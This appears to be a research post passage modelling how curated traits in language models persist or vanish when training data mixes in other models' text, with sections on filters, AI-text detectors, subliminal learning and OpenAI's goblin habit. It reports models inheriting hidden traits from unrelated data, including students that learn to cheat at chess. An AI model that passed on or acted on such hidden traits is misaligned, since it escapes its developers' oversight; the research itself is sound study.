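The number of fresh examples per generation matters more than their share, both for variety that nobody curates, such as rare words or obscure facts, and for behaviour in situations that A's own data never cover. A few hundred examples may be enough to teach such a behaviour, and adding unrelated text to the training set won't stop the model from learning it.

The share of outside data matters when A also has curated examples of the same situation, but it has to be measured within that situation. Suppose A trains on 50,000 examples per generation, of which 1,000 come from outside and never admit doubt. Overall, *m* is 2%, and with an *s* of 0.1 the formula puts A's trait at 80%. But if 300 of the outside examples answer hard medical questions and A has 900 curated answers to such questions, *m* for medicine is 25%, and the trait should eventually disappear there.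 If another 300 are about tax and A has no tax examples of its own, *m* for tax is 100%.

Adding enough coding exercises to double the training set would halve the overall *m* but change neither of those figures. A would need more than 2,700 curated medical answers to bring medicine below the 10% threshold. That calculation assumes that training on one subject doesn't affect the others. In real models it does, as when misalignment spreads from code to everyday conversation. A's good behavior in other subjects may therefore protect medicine to some extent, but the experiments don't yet show how much.

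## Can filtering keep other models' traits out?

Instead of outnumbering bad outside examples with good ones, A could remove them before training. Suppose 30 of every 100 examples come from outside and lack A's trait, and a filter lets through a tenth of those and everything else. Three of the 30 remain in a set of 73, so the inflow share falls from 30% to about 4%. If *f* is the fraction of unwanted outside examples that pass, the effective inflow is:

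*m*ₑ = *mf* / (1 − *m* + *mf*)

The threshold now applies to *m*ₑ, so A's trait persists if *s* is above 0.04, compared with 0.3 without the filter. When *s* is 0.1, a trait that would otherwise disappear settles at 59%, and the outside share below which it persists rises from 10% to 53%.

The filter can't replace curation, though. If *s* is zero, the trait still disappears, but its frequency halves about every 17 generations instead of every two. Discarding good examples by mistake matters less than letting bad ones through. If the filter also discards a fifth of A's good examples, the effective inflow rises only to 5%. But a filter that discards good and bad examples at the same rate doesn't change *m*.

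A filter's *f* can vary widely between traits. For example, a filter might remove nearly every rude answer but let through nearly every overconfident one.

### OpenAI's goblins

OpenAI's models recently picked up a habit of mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors, which was unusually easy to search for. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), the company first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025, soon after it released GPT-5.1. By then, ChatGPT was mentioning goblins 2.75 times as often as before the release.

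After GPT-5.4 brought a bigger increase in goblin mentions, OpenAI traced many of them to "Nerdy", one of several personalities that users could choose. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, a rate per response about 78 times that of ChatGPT's other responses. OpenAI then checked the reward it had used to train Nerdy. In 76.2% of the datasets it audited, the reward tended to be higher for answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" than for other answers to the same problem.

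The habit spread beyond the Nerdy personality. During training, creature mentions rose in samples without the Nerdy prompt by nearly the same proportion as in samples with it. OpenAI later found many examples containing creature words in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. That model never had a Nerdy setting, but it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did.

OpenAI inferred a feedback loop from these measurements. The reward made creature words more common in the model's outputs, some of those outputs became fine-tuning data, and training on them strengthened the habit. This is plausible, but OpenAI did not report training a comparison model without the creature examples. GPT-5.5 had also started training before anyone found the cause, so the faulty reward may have acted on it directly. It is therefore unclear how much of GPT-5.5's habit came through the data.

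OpenAI retired Nerdy in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered examples with creature words out of its training data. In its coding tool, Codex, it also instructed GPT-5.5 not to mention such creatures unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" (quoted in Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’*). The instruction suppressed the words in Codex without changing what the model had learned.

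All of this happened within OpenAI, so it isn't a case of a trait coming in from another developer's model. The company's own curation favoured an unwanted trait in a small part of its product, and the trait spread to the rest. The case shows how slowly a developer may react even to a trait that a word search can find. OpenAI noticed the goblins in November but began training another model before it knew the cause. Word filters also need to be chosen carefully, because raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons turned out to be part of the same habit, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

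### Traits hidden in unrelated data

In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues described *subliminal learning*, a kind of transfer that a word search would miss. A "student" model picks up a trait from a "teacher" model's outputs even though those outputs are unrelated to it.

*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) used the same basic design. The researchers told a teacher, the open model Qwen2.5-7B, that it loved cats, and asked it to continue short lists of numbers. They threw away every answer that contained anything except numbers in the requested format. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on about 25,800 of the lists, without the instruction about cats, and asked it in 50 ways to name its favourite animal.

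The result depended heavily on the training method. The student named the cat 3% of the time when the researchers trained all of its weights, and 87% of the time when they trained only a LoRA adapter, a very small add-on to the weights. Adapters are a common way to fine-tune a model, and training them takes relatively little compute.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect depends on adapters, because it vanished when they trained all the weights. But Feng and colleagues found that it returns with more data. Students trained on 500,000 different lists acquired the preference strongly under either method. Repeating a small set of lists many times was much less effective.

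Nief and colleagues also found that the trait can depend on the system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation. They trained a student on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher, with a system prompt that called the student ChatGPT. The student named the wolf in 98% of answers when tested with that prompt, and in 1% when the prompt called it Qwen. A developer who tested the model only under a different prompt could easily miss the trait.

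Traits less trivial than a favourite animal can pass in the same way. In *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026), the researchers steered a teacher model to cheat at chess against a program it could not beat fairly. Students trained on its number lists tried to cheat in 58% of games, compared with 11% for the original model and at most 7% for students of teachers without the tendency. In another test, the researchers taught a teacher to count letters, then trained a student on its answers to unrelated instructions. The student's accuracy at counting letters rose from 27% to 60%.

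The chess students trained on the teacher's probabilities for its 32 most likely next tokens, which contain more information than plain text and which outsiders usually can't get from a commercial model. Hidden transfer can take far more data with plain text. Dubiński and colleagues also used lists of numbers to pass on a rule to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. This took 90,000 lists with the probabilities and 4.5 million without them, and the student trained on plain text still learned the rule less well.

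### Why a shared starting point matters

In Cloud and colleagues' mathematical explanation, the teacher and student begin with the same weights. Suppose a small change Δ to those weights gave the teacher its trait. Let the matrix *J* describe how the model's outputs on the training inputs respond to small weight changes. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about *J*Δ.

If training reduces the squared difference between the two sets of outputs, its first step changes the student's weights by η*J*ᵀ*J*Δ, where η is a small positive number. To see whether this step points the same way as the teacher's change, take the product of the two:

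Δ · η*J*ᵀ*J*Δ = η‖*J*Δ‖²

A square can't be negative, so the student either moves partly in the teacher's direction or, if the two models' outputs on the inputs don't differ, doesn't move at all. This holds whatever the inputs are about. The argument fails if the two models started from different weights, because a given weight in one then has no particular relation to the same weight in the other.

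*Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that this result covers a single step near the shared starting point and doesn't guarantee that later steps keep the same direction. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, checked the later steps in a small network that recognises handwritten digits. The network had ten outputs for the digits and three extra ones with no meaning. The teacher learned to recognise digits, while the student trained only to match the teacher's three extra outputs on images of random noise.

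The student nevertheless recognised 55% of digits, where guessing would give 10%. About 78% of its training steps pointed slightly towards better digit recognition. When the researchers removed that part from each step, accuracy fell to 10%, though the student matched the extra outputs as well as before. This method filters well but requires a measure of the trait to be removed, which a developer doesn't have for a trait it hasn't noticed.

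*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) offers a more specific account for language models. An instruction such as "you love cats" shifts the model's internal activity in a roughly constant direction. That shift makes the model talk about cats and also changes which numbers it chooses, in ways peculiar to that model. A student model with the same internals can best imitate the numbers by learning the same shift, so it also learns the love of cats. In a different model, the direction that stands for cats has other side effects, so imitating the numbers does not lead the student to that direction. Steering the open model OLMo towards a trait made it worse at predicting the numbers that Qwen wrote under the same trait.

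### Transfer between different base models

Early experiments suggested that a student model was fully protected from its teacher's traits if the two had different base models. Dubiński and colleagues found the same in their letter-counting test. A student from another family, Nemotron, scored 9.5% after training on the Qwen teacher's answers and 9.3% after training on an ordinary Qwen model's answers.

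Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) showed in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* that the protection is incomplete. They used small research models from the Pythia and OLMo families, and trained many students on number lists generated by teachers with a favourite animal. They counted the runs in which a student gave the animal a higher probability than any control student did, and measured the gain in those runs.

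| How teacher and student were related | Runs above every control | Median gain in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, data in the same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different families (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

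The first four rows are for Pythia models. Transfer between different models was usually weak, but the largest gain for a pair that shared neither starting weights nor data order was 61 points. The strongest results often came after long training that also damaged the students' general language ability, so they may overstate how much transfer would happen in practice.

The barrier was much weaker when students learned from probabilities. In a second set of experiments, each student wrote ordinary text and the teacher supplied its probabilities for every next token. The preference passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs, and in the closest comparisons, pairs of identical models had no consistent advantage. Tang and colleagues had already screened animal words out of the text, but in one test most of the effect disappeared when they also left the animals' names out of the probabilities,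 which means much of that signal was not really hidden.

Ordinary prose can carry traits between families too. In experiments that Feng and colleagues call *phantom transfer*, a teacher with a preference, such as a fondness for the United Kingdom, answered everyday instructions. A second model, told which preference to look for, removed answers that showed even subtle signs of it. Students from other families still acquired the preference from the remaining answers. Later work attributed this to faint traces in the wording, which human readers and model judges could often identify. For a preference like this, *f* is above zero even when the filter's designer knows exactly which preference to remove.

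The general pattern resembles a reproductive barrier in biology. Horses and donkeys can mate, but their offspring, mules, are almost always sterile, so hardly any genes pass between the species however often they interbreed. Similarly, a model could train on a lot of text from an unrelated model and acquire few of its hidden traits. The two Pythia models with the same starting weights but a different order of data resemble populations that have partly separated and still exchange some genes.

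The comparison is imperfect because reproductive barriers block genes for visible and invisible traits alike, while a different base model hinders only the hidden signals. If B's text is full of confident guesses, any model, including A, can learn to guess confidently from it.

The barrier also doesn't protect A from its own older models, or from other developers' models built on the same open base. A developer that reuses its own models' text also has full access to their probabilities. A word filter may not be enough in that case. After every mention of goblins is removed from a model's outputs, plenty of other text by the same goblin-prone model remains, and a successor with the same base might pick up some of the habit from it. OpenAI's account doesn't include a test of this.

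### Filtering by origin

A filter that removes text by source doesn't need to recognise the trait. For data that a developer generates itself, this mostly requires keeping records. If A stores the model's name, its settings and the reward used with each example, it can later remove everything a faulty model wrote.

Scraped pages rarely come with such a record, but their date and address help indicate whether they contain AI text. A could use only web snapshots from before 2022, when AI text was rare, but those snapshots contain nothing about later events. Visokay and colleagues estimate that in August 2026, AI had written or edited text on about 6% of pages on .edu and .gov addresses, compared with 29.5% on .com.

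For everything else, the developer needs a detector. The best ones are now very accurate on fully AI-written text. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) tested general-purpose models and specialised detectors on about 36,000 documents. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and the commercial detector Pangram 4.1 each caught 97% of the fully AI-written texts. Out of 9,687 English documents by people, Gemini wrongly flagged one and Pangram none.

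If those rates held on the web, *f* would be 0.03. If we use the 24% of pages with AI text as a rough stand-in for *m*, the effective inflow would be about 0.9%. In the original example, A's rate of admitted doubt settled at 56%. With a filter that stopped 97% of B's text, it would settle at about 98%.

Real pages are harder to filter because people often write a text and have a model polish it. On a smaller sample of such texts, Claude Fable 5.2, the best model Desai and colleagues tested, recognised 81%, and one specialised detector recognised 48%. If half of the AI text on the web were of this kind and a fifth of it got through, the effective inflow would be about 3.5% instead of 0.9%. Lightly polished text probably carries less of the model's character, so 3.5% may overstate the problem.

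A developer can catch more mixed text by acting on weaker evidence, but it will then discard more human writing. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found that the detector GPTZero wrongly flagged human writing as AI about ten times as often when "mixed" and low-confidence verdicts counted as AI. A detector's accuracy can also depend on the language. Binoculars, one of the two detectors that Visokay and colleagues used, caught only 15% of the AI text in their non-English test, so they used it only on English pages.

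A might prefer to remove only other developers' text and keep its own model's returning text. This is nearly possible for text by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, since Fable 5.2 named the right company for almost all of it. But Fable 5.2 did so for only 35% of texts by models from eight other developers. Three of the detectors attributed at least 89% of the texts by Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, to Claude. Desai and colleagues think this is consistent with reports that Moonshot distilled Claude. A filter that used one of these three detectors to keep Claude's text would therefore also keep most of Kimi K3's.

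Reducing the amount of text from one source should also limit hidden transfer, which takes many examples. A filter that stopped 97% of 500,000 number lists would leave 15,000. In Feng and colleagues' experiments, a student model with all its weights trainable barely responded even to 25,800 lists. This is only a rough guide, because pretraining on varied web text could work differently from fine-tuning on number lists.

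### What filtering costs

Checking every page is expensive. Desai and colleagues put the price at $27 per 1,000 documents with OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and $376 with Pangram's standard service. An average Common Crawl snapshot contains 1.59 billion pages with enough text to analyse, so checking a whole snapshot with Sol would cost about $43 million if web pages cost as much to check as the test documents. Large developers could afford that, but they would more likely run a small open detector themselves and accept more errors.

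The larger drawback may be the lost data. Removing every page with AI-written or AI-edited text would discard about a quarter of the web pages in Common Crawl, and a third of the English-only pages. Some of these pages contain a person's knowledge in a model's wording. Others contain things A's model could usefully learn, just as Vu and colleagues' small models improved at each other's school subjects.

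An origin filter also removes outside text that already shows A's trait. In the earlier calculations, having just 1% good examples in the outside data was enough to keep the trait from disappearing. If A blocked all outside text and then lost the trait through a mistake in its own training, there would be no outside examples to restore it.

A could limit the loss by filtering AI text only on subjects where it curates a trait. It might exclude AI-written medical pages, where its model's admissions of doubt matter most, but accept AI-written pages about programming. Hidden traits could still get in because text on any subject can carry them, but A would have less reason to worry about them in text from models with a different base model.

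## How well does the biological model fit language models?

The swamping threshold comes from a model in which an organism either carries an allele or doesn't. A language model's trait might instead vary by degree. For example, how strongly A hedges in its answers could be a single disposition that curation strengthens in each generation and outside text weakens again.

Let *x* be the setting of this dial, on a scale from 0 (the level of the outside text) to 1 (the level A's curators want). Suppose curation closes a fraction *k* of the remaining distance to the target, so that *x* becomes *x* + *k*(1 − *x*). A then mixes in a share *m* of outside text, and the next model learns the average:

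*x*′ = (1 − *m*)(*x* + *k*(1 − *x*))

The dial stops moving when *x*′ = *x*, which gives:

*x*\* = (1 − *m*)*k* / (*m* + *k* − *mk*)

The model therefore settles at a weighted average of the target and the outside level, and *x*\* is the weight on the target. With *k* at 0.2, the weight is 0.79 when *m* is 0.05 and 0.44 when *m* is 0.2. For the same values of *m*, the discrete model with *s* at 0.2 gives 0.75 and zero. The continuous model has no threshold, and the weight is still 0.17 when half the data come from outside. When *k* and *m* are small, its rule is the same as Barton's for traits such as height.

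Mixing multiplies the trait by 1 − *m* in both models, but curation works differently. In the discrete model, curation adds roughly *s* × *p*(1 − *p*), which approaches zero as the trait becomes rare, because selection can only make existing good answers more common. In the dial model, it adds *k*(1 − *x*), which is largest when the language model is furthest from the target.

The dial equation also fits a yes-or-no trait if A's staff edit answers instead of choosing among them. Suppose they add an admission of doubt to a fraction *k* of the answers that lack one. The trait's share then rises from *p* to *p* + *k*(1 − *p*), and the threshold disappears. So the threshold depends on the method of curation as well as the kind of trait.

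Curators who only choose among answers can also turn a dial, but only if the answers differ. Suppose answers vary around *x* in a bell curve with variance *V*, and the chance of keeping an answer falls with its distance from the target, following a bell curve with variance *W*. The average of the kept answers then moves a fraction *k* = *V*/(*V* + *W*) of the way from *x* to the target. If *W* is four times *V*, *k* is 0.2 and the kept answers have 80% of the original variance. If nothing restores the variety and *V* falls by half, *k* drops to 0.11, and at *m* = 0.2 the dial settles at 0.31 instead of 0.44.

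### Jenkin's objection to Darwin

Biologists once argued over a similar question. In an 1867 review of Darwin's *Origin of Species*, the engineer Fleeming Jenkin imagined a species in which a million animals are born and ten thousand survive to breed. One animal has a one in fifty chance of surviving, twice the usual chance. If it survives, it mates with an ordinary animal and their young inherit half the advantage. The grandchildren inherit a quarter, and after a few generations nobody could detect it. Jenkin concluded that such a variant would be "swamped by numbers", but accepted that it would take over if its descendants inherited the full advantage.

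Biologists later named the first possibility blending inheritance. Mendel's work answered the objection by showing that genes pass on whole. Jenkin also miscounted, giving the favoured animal 100 young when it should have had 200. Ten thousand breeding animals make 5,000 pairs, and each pair needs 200 young to produce a million in total. With 200, the number of descendants at least doubles each time the advantage halves, so the advantage spreads thinly over the population rather than being destroyed.

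Blending makes things harder for Jenkin's lone animal but removes the threshold for A, because the animal is one in a million while A's curation affects every answer. Jenkin himself granted that selection could lengthen the legs of hares, since each generation includes enormous numbers of hares with legs slightly longer than average. A is in the same position if many of its model's answers hedge a little more than the rest. If the answers A wants are very rare and the next model averages them with ordinary ones, A's position is closer to that of the lone animal.

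Gilestro applies Jenkin's argument to a model trained on the combined outputs of several parents. Suppose one of ten parent models gives a certain useful answer once in 10,000 outputs, and the child learns from 100 outputs. If all 100 come from one randomly chosen parent, there is a one in ten chance that it's the parent that gives the answer, and then a 1% chance that the answer appears, so the overall chance is 0.1%. If the outputs come equally from all ten parents, the answer makes up one in 100,000 of them, and the chance that it appears is also 0.1%. Gilestro proved that the two methods are equally likely to pass on rare items in general, but that using all the parents is safer for common ones.

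This kind of averaging leaves each answer intact, so it corresponds only to the mixing step, which the discrete and dial models share. Averaging two models' weights is closer to what Jenkin had in mind. When Gilestro merged specialist models with 7 billion parameters this way, the merged model scored 0.41 on hard tasks, no better than the best specialist. Sending each question to the right specialist gave a score of 0.50. Averaging diluted the specialists' skills, and it could also dilute a curated trait if a developer merged its model with someone else's.

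### Which traits come in degrees?

Some behaviours have no halfway point. Gilestro taught pairs of language models opposite conventions for ambiguous requests, such as requests to sort a list that don't give a direction, and then averaged their weights. When the conventions conflicted completely, the merged models scored between 0.02 and 0.16 on these requests in three runs, while each parent scored about 0.24. In image classifiers, accuracy fell from 0.97 to 0.03 as the share of conflicting labels rose. Gilestro concludes that models inherit conventions (ways of answering a class of questions), and that two conflicting conventions are like two alleles of one gene.

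Those experiments merged weights rather than training on mixed text. But Krestnikov's small models, which did learn from mixed text, also kept the alternatives separate. They divided their probability between the right and false answers instead of producing a number in between.

The best evidence that a trait can vary by degree, like a dial, comes from inside the models. Wang and colleagues could strengthen or weaken an internal feature for dubious characters, and Blank and colleagues traced a teacher model's love of cats to a shift in one direction of its internal activity, which can also be larger or smaller. But a successor that starts from fresh weights learns only from text. If an internal dial sets the chance that an answer admits doubt, but each answer either does or doesn't, the text contains only two kinds of answer. Curators choose between them, the successor learns the resulting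 proportions, and the discrete equations apply again. An internal dial can avoid the threshold if single answers show different degrees of the trait, or if the next model starts from the old weights.

Even a trait that varies by degree can behave like an allele. *On Modeling Cognition and Culture* (Henrich and Boyd, 2002) models people who hold a belief anywhere between 0 and 1 and learn it by watching others. Learners have to infer the belief from behaviour, and the belief they infer is on average closer than the original to one of two *attractors*, at 0 and 1. One of the paper's examples is sharecropping contracts in Illinois, nearly all of which split the crop either equally or two to one, presumably because ratios in between are awkward to think about.

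In Henrich and Boyd's simulation, 200 people started with beliefs spread evenly between 0 and 1. Each act of learning halved the distance to one of the attractors, and people with beliefs near 1 were about 5% more likely to be copied than people with beliefs near 0. Within a few rounds, almost everyone was close to 0 or 1. From then on, the 5% advantage decided which belief spread, just as it would with two alleles. The simulation did not include migration. If newcomers all arrived with a belief of 0, the one-copy formula would put the threshold at just under 5%.

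Refusals and stock warnings probably behave like alleles, since an answer either contains one or doesn't. Tone and confidence are more likely to vary continuously, unless models tend to adopt either a confident style or a cautious one.

### The telephone game

Cells copy genes almost perfectly, but language models change what they pass on. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) measured these changes by passing texts along chains of 50 steps. At each step, a model received the previous text and had to rephrase it, continue it or write something inspired by it. The experiment used six models from 2023 and 2024, 20 human-written starting texts, and five chains for each combination of model, task and text.

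One starting text was an angry message insulting someone who had mocked the writer's war service. After 50 rounds of continuation by GPT-3.5, it had become a loving farewell to a dead friend. After 50 rounds of rephrasing, it still ended a friendship, but more politely. In general, texts changed more when the task left the model more freedom. Toxicity quickly fell to almost zero.

Perez and colleagues described each drift with a straight line fitted to the starting and final scores:

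final score = (1 − strength) × starting score + strength × attractor

This is the dial equation with the model's own habits in place of the curator. The strength measures the combined pull of all 50 steps, so the pull at each step is much weaker. If the overall strength were 0.9 and every step pulled equally, each step would close about 4.5% of the remaining distance.

Such a pull can help or harm A. With *k* at 0.2 and *m* at 0.05, the dial settles at 0.79 without the pull. Suppose each new model also moves 10% of the way towards an attractor of its own. If the attractor is at A's target, the dial settles at 0.86. If it is at the outside level, the dial settles at 0.54, even though the inflow and the curation haven't changed.

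A single-step test may not reveal the attractor, the level at which a chain of repeated steps settles. When the task was to write something inspired by the text, Mistral-7B's output was less toxic than Llama3-8B's after one step, but Llama3-8B's was much less toxic than Mistral-7B's after nine. Chains that alternated between these two models often settled between the levels each reached alone, but not always, so averaging two models' levels doesn't reliably predict where a mixed chain will settle.

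For both Llama3 models, the texts split into two groups, one cheerful and one gloomy. A straight line can have only one attractor, so it describes this case poorly, and the two-attractor model fits better. The chains also involved no retraining. They show how models rewrite text, which affects what enters the next training set, but retraining could cause further changes.

### Other differences from biology

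One training example can change many traits, as when training on bad code makes a model malicious in conversation. Single genes can also affect several traits, but the threshold formula leaves this out and includes only selection on the trait itself. Curated values are harder to preserve if a developer checks outside text only for the trait it cares about, since text on another subject could undermine that trait. The developer's own good examples make preservation easier if they improve behaviour beyond the subjects they cover.

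Developers can also bring back a trait they have lost, which makes survival much easier. An island population can't recover an allele once the last copy is gone, but a company can keep old weights and old data. Some plants have a similar backup in seeds that stay dormant in the soil for years, and Gilestro tested the equivalent for models. Three lines of language models each learned a new skill in each of six generations. When each line also merged with another line every generation, accuracy ended at 0.27. When it merged instead with its own version from three generations earlier, accuracy ended at 0.66. Lines that never merged did best, at 0.80. The test measured skills, not values.

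Stored examples might be more useful than stored weights, because going back to old weights discards what the model has learned since. Suppose *s* is 0.2 and *m* is 0.25, so that the trait would eventually vanish. The trait settles at 16% instead if A fills another 2% of each training set with saved answers that show it. Going back to an old model once would only restart the decline. With either method, A's staff have to know which trait to save, or notice that it has gone.

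Model families have few generations, which also favours survival. With the same *s* and *m*, a trait that starts in every output is still in 48% of them after three generations and 34% after five. A company might replace its whole training method before the trait got close to zero. But having few generations also slows recovery. The generations are also irregular, and one with heavy inflow or careless curation can remove more of a trait than several good ones restore.

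### Opinion dynamics

Two theories from the study of people offer alternatives to population genetics. In opinion dynamics, each person holds a view on a numerical scale and repeatedly averages it with other people's views. If nobody holds on to their original view, people who are all connected to each other usually end up agreeing. In 1990, the sociologist Noah Friedkin and the mathematician Eugene Johnsen added stubbornness by making each person's next opinion depend partly on the average of the opinions around them and partly on their own original opinion.

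If A's stubbornness is *k*, its original opinion is 1, and it gives weight *m* to an outside source fixed at 0, the rule becomes:

*x*′ = (1 − *k*)(1 − *m*)*x* + *k*

This is the dial model with curation after mixing. It settles at *k*/(*m* + *k* − *mk*), which is 0.56 when *k* = *m* = 0.2, compared with 0.44 when mixing comes last. Vu and colleagues' equation for their regression models has the same form, with the original data in place of the original opinion.

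Opinion dynamics handles networks easily and predicts that stubborn parties never fully converge. If A and B have original opinions at opposite ends of a 100-point scale, each has a stubbornness of 0.2, and each takes half its data from the other, they still end up 20 points apart. The theory suits a developer that reuses a fixed set of examples or writes to a fixed specification. It fits less well when a judge chooses among the model's own answers, because it doesn't account for running out of good answers. It also assumes that the original opinion stays fixed, which fails if the judge's preferences shift toward the model's outputs.

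### Cultural evolution

Migrants can adopt local customs but can't change their genes. Researchers who study cultural evolution use this to explain why neighbouring groups stay different. Henrich and Boyd (1998), in *The Evolution of Conformist Transmission and the Emergence of Between-Group Differences*, consider two groups in which 5% of people learn from the other group and the rest learn from their own. If everyone copies faithfully, the groups become alike. Henrich and Boyd say the difference shrinks by 5% per generation, though it shrinks by 10% if both groups change. They propose that *conformist transmission* counteracts this, with people adopting the most common behaviour more often than its share would suggest. For example, if 60% of a group does something, 65% of the next generation might do it.

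Mesoudi (2018), in *Migration, acculturation, and the maintenance of between-group cultural variation*, calculated how much conformity it takes to keep groups different despite migration. In the model, five groups each began with a different custom. At every step, a share *m* of people moved at random, and then everyone looked at five members of their current group and tended to adopt the majority's custom. Mesoudi measured the differences between groups on a scale from 0 (every group has the same mix of customs) to 1 (each group has only its own custom). Differences between real countries in a survey of values are about 0.08 on this scale.

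When 10% of people moved in each step and nobody conformed, the differences disappeared within 30 steps. A conformity of 0.2, on a scale where 1 means always following the majority, kept them at about 0.35. No amount of conformity preserved them when more than half the people moved.

A second model had one cooperative group, joined by newcomers who didn't cooperate. Cooperation usually either stayed above 80% or vanished, because conformity helps whichever behaviour is in the majority. When conformity was too weak to preserve cooperation, it collapsed in about 100 steps, compared with several thousand when nobody conformed.

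Unlike a migrant, a web page doesn't pick up local customs after it reaches A's training set. But A could have its own model rewrite outside pages before training on them, which might give some of them A's habits. A model could also conform by showing the most common habit in its data more often than the data do. The most extreme case is the model described earlier that always gave its most probable answer, which kept its trait until half its data came from outside.

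It is unclear whether models conform when they learn, because some of Gilestro's retrained networks favoured the most common items and others did the opposite. The evidence for people is also incomplete. Migrant families often move about halfway to local values in a generation, but Mesoudi notes that nobody has shown conformity is the reason.

### What each theory predicts

The table shows how common a trait would be in the long run if it starts in most outputs and never appears in the outside text. The dial's figures are positions on the 0-to-1 scale, written as percentages. The values of *s* and *k* are comparable because selection of strength *s* closes about a fraction *s* of the remaining gap when a trait is already common. For conformity, each new answer follows the majority of five random examples, and nobody curates.

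| Theory | *m* = 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.30 | If the trait starts at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population genetics (*s* = 0.2) | 75% | 50% | 25% | 0% | 0% | Reaches the same level |
| Dial or stubborn opinion (*k* = 0.2) | 79% | 64% | 53% | 44% | 32% | Reaches the same level |
| Conformist copying | 95% | 89% | 80% | 0% | 0% | Disappears at every *m* |

Conformity protects a common trait best when inflow is low, but its protection also fails most abruptly. The trait falls from about 72% to zero as *m* passes 0.165. Population genetics predicts a steady decline to zero, while the dial never reaches zero.

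### An experiment to tell them apart

Watching a curated model lose its trait would be a poor way to tell the three accounts apart. If *m* is 0.25 and the trait starts at 90%, population genetics predicts 33% after five generations, conformity 38% and the dial 42%. Small errors in measuring *s* or *k* could hide such differences.

The theories diverge much faster when the trait starts out rare. If it starts at 5%, the dial reaches 18% after one generation and 35% after five. Population genetics predicts a slow fall, to 4.6% after one generation and 3.4% after five. Under conformity, the trait drops immediately to about 0.1%.

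A research group could test this with a small open model, a fixed file of another model's text, and two traits, such as a set warning that is either present or absent and a level of confidence that a fixed grader scores from 0 to 100. In each generation, the model would write several answers to every question and an unchanging judge would pick the best. The researchers would then mix in the outside text and train a fresh copy of the original model. They would start some runs with the trait common and others with it rare, and repeat each with several random seeds. If the discrete model suits the warning and the continuous model suits confidence, only the warning should show a threshold.

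Other versions of the experiment would test these explanations. Runs without a judge would show whether the model conforms or has an attractor of its own. Replacing the judge with an editor that adds the warning to a fixed share of answers should remove the threshold. Continuing from the previous generation's weights would test whether an internal setting carries over even when it doesn't show in the text. The researchers should also plot the individual confidence scores, because an average of 50 could mean that every answer is moderately confident or that half are certain and half are very cautious.

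Training would have to be thorough enough for the model to reproduce a known mix of examples before the main runs began. If training were as light as in Liu and Han's experiment, the original weights would keep the trait near its starting level regardless of the inflow, and the results could look like stubbornness even if curation had no effect.
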